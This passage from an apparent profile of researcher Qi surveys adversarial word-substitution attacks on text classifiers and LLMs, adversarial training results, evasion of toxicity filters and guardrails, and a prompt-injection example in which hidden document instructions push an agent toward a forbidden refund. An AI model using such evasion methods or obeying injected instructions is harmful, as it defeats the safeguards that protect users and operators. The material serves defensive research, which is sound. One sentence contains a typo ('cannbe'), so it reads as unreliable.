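Qi said in her talk that changing the search method never altered the success rate by more than 20%, while changing the constraints altered it by over 60%. If she meant percentage points, which she did not specify, the published results support her general conclusion that constraints matter more than the search method, but not the 20% limit. The gap between the best and worst search methods was under 20 points in ten of the fifteen settings, but reached 34 points in one, where success ranged from 49% to 82%. The gap in that setting was still 29 points without the deliberately crude method that replaced words in random order.

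The 60% figure fits better. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, beam search succeeded against BERT on 20% of texts in one setting and 89% in another. The two settings differed in their sources of replacement words as well as their constraints, so the constraints may not explain the whole gap. In the film-review table, which better isolates the effect of the constraints, they changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while the choice between the two search methods changed it by less than 4. TextAttack's developers advise in its documentation against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ.

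### Adversarial training

The remaining complaint was that the attacks had no clear benefit. TextFooler's designers had reported that adversarial training, the most obvious use, made models more robust, while GeneticAttack's had found no effect. In the human-judgement study, Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to one copy of a film-review training set and 825 examples from the stricter attack to another. Neither addition significantly changed robustness. Results varied so much between training runs that the improvement reported earlier might have come from one lucky run.

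Cost was another obstacle, because some attacks ran the model tens of thousands of times to produce one example. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, proposed a cheaper method called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". TextFooler deletes words one at a time to find the important ones, which takes a separate run of the model for each word. A2T instead calculates how sensitive the model's error $L$ is to the embedding $e_i$ of each word $x_i$:

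$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

A2T computes the importance of every word with one forward and one backward pass through the model. It also uses a smaller network to check that altered sentences keep their meaning. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

Training then minimises the error on ordinary and altered texts together:

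$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct answer and $A$ is the attack. Yoo and Qi set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives both errors equal weight. They trained each model for one round on ordinary data and then for three more rounds. Before each of those three, they generated new adversarial examples equal to about 20% of the training set, so the model kept learning from attacks on its current weaknesses.

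The table below gives attack success rates against BERT before and after this training. IMDB and Movie Reviews contain film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for judging whether one follows from the other.

| Attack | IMDB | Movie Reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
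| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The training worked well against A2T itself. It also helped against the other four attacks in 30 of 32 comparisons, which included tests on a second model, RoBERTa, but many of the gains were tiny. On Movie Reviews, the dataset where the 2020 study had found no benefit, TextFooler's success rate fell by only one point.

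Yoo and Qi also showed, as the earlier work on images had, that it matters whether an attacker can adapt. The retrained model correctly classified 94% of the altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the original BERT. But when TextFooler searched for new alterations against the retrained model, it succeeded on 66% of reviews. Some of those successes must be doubtful, because TextFooler used its original loose constraints.

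Accuracy on ordinary text rose in six of eight cases, though never by much more than half a percentage point. In a small test in the TextAttack paper, by contrast, training an LSTM against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2% to 30% but cut its accuracy on ordinary text from 77% to 62%. A version of A2T that took its replacement words from BERT's predictions, which fit the sentence but may change its meaning, also usually reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

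### Large language models

These results are for LSTMs, convolutional networks, BERT and RoBERTa. More recent studies have found that changes of wording can also make large language models misclassify text. In one example from *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), substituting two words changed the classification of a text by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, from positive to negative. The attack succeeded more often when it could change more words and choose from more synonyms, as the group's work on constraints would suggest. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports natural-looking changes that caused errors by GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 70B on four classification tasks. These changes often worked on other models too.

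*CluCERT* (2025), by other researchers, presents a way to certify that a language model's answer will stay the same under a limited number of word substitutions, with tests on GPT-3.5. The models tested in these studies are all now well behind the leading ones, so the results show that the weakness persisted in large language models but not how common it is in current systems.

Researchers still use TextAttack. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used it to test a new defence against TextFooler and two other attacks, and noted the library's limited support for newer methods. The software page lists 21 attacks, all but one from 2021 or earlier. It also offers a tool that rewords prompts and collects a language model's replies to each version.

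The criticism that word substitutions change the meaning has also persisted. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore tests changes to single characters, citing the 2020 human-judgement study and later work in which 56.5% of an attack's alterations changed the meaning. This returns to the approach of DeepWordBug, but changing one letter can also turn a word into a different one. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of surface changes instead of an automated search, and treats meaning, fluency and the validity of each alteration as part of any test of robustness.

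## Language model safeguards at Amazon, and views on AI safety

At AWS, Qi worked on commercial products as well as research. Most of the products are part of Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build applications with language models. Qi reports that she helped launch more than ten Bedrock features between 2022 and 2024. They include tools for evaluating models, customising them with a company's own data, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. She also lists guardrails, which are filters outside a model that check its inputs or outputs. For 2025, she lists an "Agent Policy Engine" and a security agent. Teams built all of these products, and Qi's individual contribution is not public.

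### Guardrails

A Bedrock customer assembles a guardrail from several kinds of filter. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six:

- **Content filters** look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to override the model's instructions. The customer sets how strict they are.
- **Denied topics** are subjects that the customer wants to keep out, such as illegal investment advice in a banking application.
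- **Word filters** block exact words or phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names.
- **Sensitive information filters** block or mask personal details.
- **Contextual grounding checks** compare an answer with a source document and flag anything the document does not support.
- **Automated Reasoning checks** test an answer against a set of logical rules.

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail checks each user message against all the chosen filters at once. If any filter flags the message, the user gets a preset refusal. Otherwise the guardrail checks the model's answer in the same way, then blocks it, masks the sensitive parts or passes it on unchanged.

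A misspelling should get past a filter that looks for an exact word. The content filters are more flexible because they use machine learning models, but Qi's earlier work had shown that such models can misclassify altered text.

### Rules for agents

An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by issuing a refund through a company's payment software. Its actions may do harm even if its text looks innocent. The "Agent Policy Engine" on Qi's page is probably the product described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. That product checks what an agent tries to do. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

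The check takes place at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the agent may issue refunds below $500, but not on orders more than 90 days old. The gateway allows a $300 refund on an order from last week, but refuses a $700 refund, or a $300 refund on an order from four months ago. Unlike a language model, the gateway always makes the same decision on the same request.

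AWS put the check outside the model because a model cannot reliably tell commands from data. An attacker may hide an instruction in a document that the agent reads, and the agent may then try to issue a forbidden refund. The hidden instruction has no effect on the gateway, which only checks the request against the rules.

However, the gateway controls only the tool requests that pass through it, and its rules may be wrong. AWS's software can detect rules that contradict each other or allow everything, but it cannot detect that a company typed $500 when it meant $50. The agent can still give a customer false information, or issue a permitted refund to someone who does not deserve one.

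The security agent instead looks for weaknesses in customers' software. AWS says it reads an application's code and documentation, tries multi-step attacks, and proposes fixes for any flaws it finds. The company released a preview in December 2025 and made the agent's penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's own systems) generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026).

### Making toxicity classifiers more robust

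Qi's research at AWS included the classifiers that such filters depend on. Toxicity classifiers face deliberate evasion more often than most classifiers do, because people who post abuse have a reason to disguise it. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) used tests built on TextAttack to see how easily small changes to a toxic text make a classifier label it benign.

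One of their targets was a multilabel classifier, which can give a comment several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". An attack counted as successful only if it removed every toxic label. Attacks succeeded on 98.75% of the toxic comments that the classifier had originally caught, and changed about 7% of the words on average. Attacks on another classifier, which sorted tweets into benign, offensive and hateful, had a success rate of 72%.

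The team then retrained the tweet classifier with adversarial examples and ran the attack again from scratch. In the table, recall is the share of unaltered tweets in a category that the classifier recognises, averaged over the three categories.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets | 72.2% | 0.710 |
| With examples from one attack | 11.2% | 0.723 |
| With examples from several attacks | 6.1% | 0.641 |

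Training on several attacks produced the most robust classifier, but that classifier performed worse on ordinary text. Bespalov and colleagues attributed this to the larger number of adversarial examples, or altered texts, in its training data. For most operators this is a poor trade-off, since most posts are ordinary. The team recommended training on one attack by default, which did not reduce recall.

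The loss of recall may be less serious than it looks. Only 145 of the roughly 2,500 test tweets were hateful, but that category counts for a third of the average, so missing about 30 more hateful tweets would explain the whole drop. The classifier still ranked tweets almost as well as before (its AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.932), so an operator might recover some of the loss by adjusting the score at which it flags a tweet.

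The two attack success rates are not quite comparable either, because the classifier in the second row was tested on the same attack it was trained on, while the one in the third row was tested on an attack left out of its training. This makes the third row's 6% the more impressive result.

### TaeBench

The 2023 success rates depend on automatic checks that the altered text keeps its meaning, and the group's earlier work with human judges had shown that such checks can be unreliable. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) therefore set out in *TaeBench* to build a cleaner collection of toxic adversarial examples. In one bad example they found, an attack had turned an insult to local politicians into "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!", which a classifier would be right to call benign.

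They ran 25 versions of existing attacks and collected 936,742 altered texts, about two-thirds of them from the methods of the 2023 study. Four filters then reduced the collection:

| After this step | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Checking grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
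| Removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Removing text that is no longer toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

For the last step they used two models, and kept a text only if both judged it toxic. The human ratings come from samples of 200 texts at each step. With samples that small, the rise in toxicity is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and the rise in naturalness could be due to chance. In the raw figures, roughly one "successful" attack in nine produced non-toxic text, which suggests that the rates in the 2023 study are somewhat too high.

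Zhu and colleagues then tried the collection on four moderation systems that had played no part in creating it. They also made benign adversarial examples, which are harmless texts altered to look toxic to a classifier. These are the results for comments from Wikipedia discussion pages:

| System | Toxic examples missed | Benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 77.2% | 3.5% |
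| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails (Nvidia) with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 60.3% |

NeMo Guardrails has the best score in the first column, but it also flagged most of the harmless examples. Llama Guard made the opposite mistake, letting harmful examples through. Attack success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a filter, since one that blocked everything would score a perfect 0%.

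The same problem appeared in adversarial training, and here the team found a partial remedy. They retrained Detoxify with different additions to its training data:

| Added examples | Toxic examples missed | Benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, unfiltered | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Toxic, filtered | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Toxic and benign in balance, filtered | 22.9% | 4.0% |

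A model trained only on toxic adversarial examples seems to learn that altered text is toxic. Adding an equal number of benign ones corrected most of this and lowered performance on ordinary comments by less than two points. It helped a second model, DistilBERT, less: that model still flagged 53% of the benign examples. Filtering the examples for quality made almost no difference to training, so its main value is in making tests fairer. All of these tests used fixed examples, not adaptive attacks.

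### Detecting hallucinations

A language model can also do harm with polite text that is false, an error researchers call a hallucination. Bedrock's grounding check needs a source document, which is often unavailable. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) proposed comparing the answer with other models' answers instead. Their method, FINCH-ZK, relies on the idea that different models seldom invent the same false detail.

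In one of their examples, a model wrote that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport took his doctorate at Berkeley, when in fact it was at Brandeis. The system deals with such an answer in five steps:

1. It rewords the original question in several ways and sends the versions to different models, collecting ten answers in the standard setting.
2. It splits the answer under test into sentences.
3. Another model, the judge, compares each sentence with each of the ten answers. It gives 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if the answer contradicts it, and 0.5 if it cannot tell.
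4. The system averages these values and flags sentences with high scores.
5. A further model corrects the flagged sentences, then revises the whole text with the help of the other answers.

The score of a sentence $b$ is a weighted average, where $s_j$ is the judge's value for answer $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight given to that answer:

$$\text{score}(b) = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In an invented example, seven of ten equally weighted answers name Brandeis, two do not mention the doctorate and one repeats Berkeley. The score is $(7 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0)/10 = 0.8$, which is high enough to suggest an error.

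The team tested detection on 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the false statements. They compared methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong items that the method flags). For whole answers, FINCH-ZK scored 65.1, compared with 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares repeated answers from one model. For single sentences, the scores were 49.2 and 46.8. FINCH-ZK flagged 53% of the false sentences, but more than half of the sentences it flagged were correct. The team's reported improvement of up to 39% is relative to a much weaker method, a simple GPT-4 judge from a 2023 study.

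Using several models also mattered less than the choice of judge. The score for whole answers fell from 65.1 to 62.0 when one model supplied all ten answers, and rose to 76.3 when the team replaced the standard judge with Llama 4 Scout.

They tested correction on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 68.2% to 76.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, gains of about 8 and 17 questions. With three comparison answers instead of ten, Claude scored 69.7%, slightly worse than with no correction. In a separate test, three people compared original and corrected answers to 50 questions without knowing which was which, and preferred the corrected version for 42 of them. But the corrected answers were about 50% longer, so the raters may have preferred them partly for the extra detail.

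Detection by this method, with ten comparison answers, cost 36 times as much as producing the original answer, and detection with correction cost 40 times as much. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that models may share a false belief, in which case agreement makes the error look more trustworthy. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues more broadly that without outside knowledge, a detector can measure only a model's confidence or consistency, not whether it is correct. Comparing models helps with errors that only one of them makes, as *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) had also found, but it cannot expose a mistake that they all learned from similar data.

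### How robust guardrails are now

By May 2026 AWS was advising customers to treat a language model as "an untrusted actor". It warned that hidden instructions can bypass both a model's safety training and the developer's standing instructions. AWS was promoting its own separate filters as an alternative, but the warning fits the research on adversarial examples. AWS updates the filters periodically to deal with new kinds of attack, and tells customers to keep testing them.

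AWS does not say in these accounts how many attacks get through. The number cannbe inferred from the TaeBench results, because the systems tested there are now several generations old. Filters are still useful against careless or casual abuse. Where a mistake would be serious, a fixed rule on what the agent may do is safer, because clever wording cannot change it. Qi's teams also published papers in 2025 on automated testing of language models' safeguards, which can help developers find weaknesses before attackers do.

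### Teaching and talks

Qi's public statements on AI safety mostly concern this technical work. In late 2024 she gave a keynote titled "Improving toxicity guardrails' adversarial robustness" at a workshop on responsible multimodal models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Her graduate seminar in spring 2024 was broader, covering the risks and benefits of generative AI. One of its aims was "to expose the trade-offs", according to the University of Virginia's *Syllabus* (2024). Students did most of the teaching. One team presented the week's research and led the discussion, and another wrote it up as a blog post. Qi taught a similar seminar in spring 2025 as a general overview of the field.

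Neither syllabus nor the news page on Qi's website gives her own opinion on catastrophic risk, regulation, or how soon more powerful AI will arrive. She co-authored a report that discusses regulation at length, but it presents the views of a group.

### *Securing the Future of GenAI*

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) summarises the discussions at a one-day workshop at Google in October 2023, which Google organised with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 14 authors came from universities, Google and two US defence research agencies. Qi gave her affiliation as the University of Virginia, although she was working at AWS at the time.

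The group called alignment a "still open problem". Alignment means making a model reliably do what people intend. They noted that attackers can often reword a harmful request so that a model answers it, and that customising a model can weaken its safety training. There was also no agreed measure of alignment, so nobody could rank models by how aligned they were.

They doubted that guardrails would solve the problem. They wrote that filters on a model's output did not seem to work, and that theoretical results suggested no such filter could be fully robust. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone. But a proof that some attacks will always succeed does not show how many will, so a filter that stops most of them may still be worth having. The group expected developers and attackers to keep competing without a final winner, much as they do in cybersecurity.

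They also warned that some laws required more than the technology could deliver. For example, the European Union and the US government both promoted labels or watermarks for AI-generated content, but no existing watermark could withstand a capable attacker. The group suggested that lawmakers consider penalties for removing watermarks as well as duties for the companies that add them.

Their report ends with four recommendations:

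- **Match regulation to risk.** Governments should use expert groups that can respond quickly, try out rules on a small scale first, and set different requirements for different uses.
- **Bring fields together.** Journals and funding bodies should reward work that crosses disciplines.
- **Share lessons from failures.** Companies and researchers should exchange information about attacks and faults, as cybersecurity teams have done since the United States set up a coordination centre in 1988.
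- **Develop safeguards outside the model.** Researchers should try to make the whole system safe, instead of concentrating on a perfect model.

The first three are sensible but general. The group did not say, for instance, who would decide which uses are risky or what would persuade competing companies to reveal their failures. The fourth covers much more than text filters, so it need not conflict with the group's doubts about guardrails. It includes securing the connections between a model and other software, and building several layers of defence so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. The gateway that checks an agent's actions is one such safeguard.
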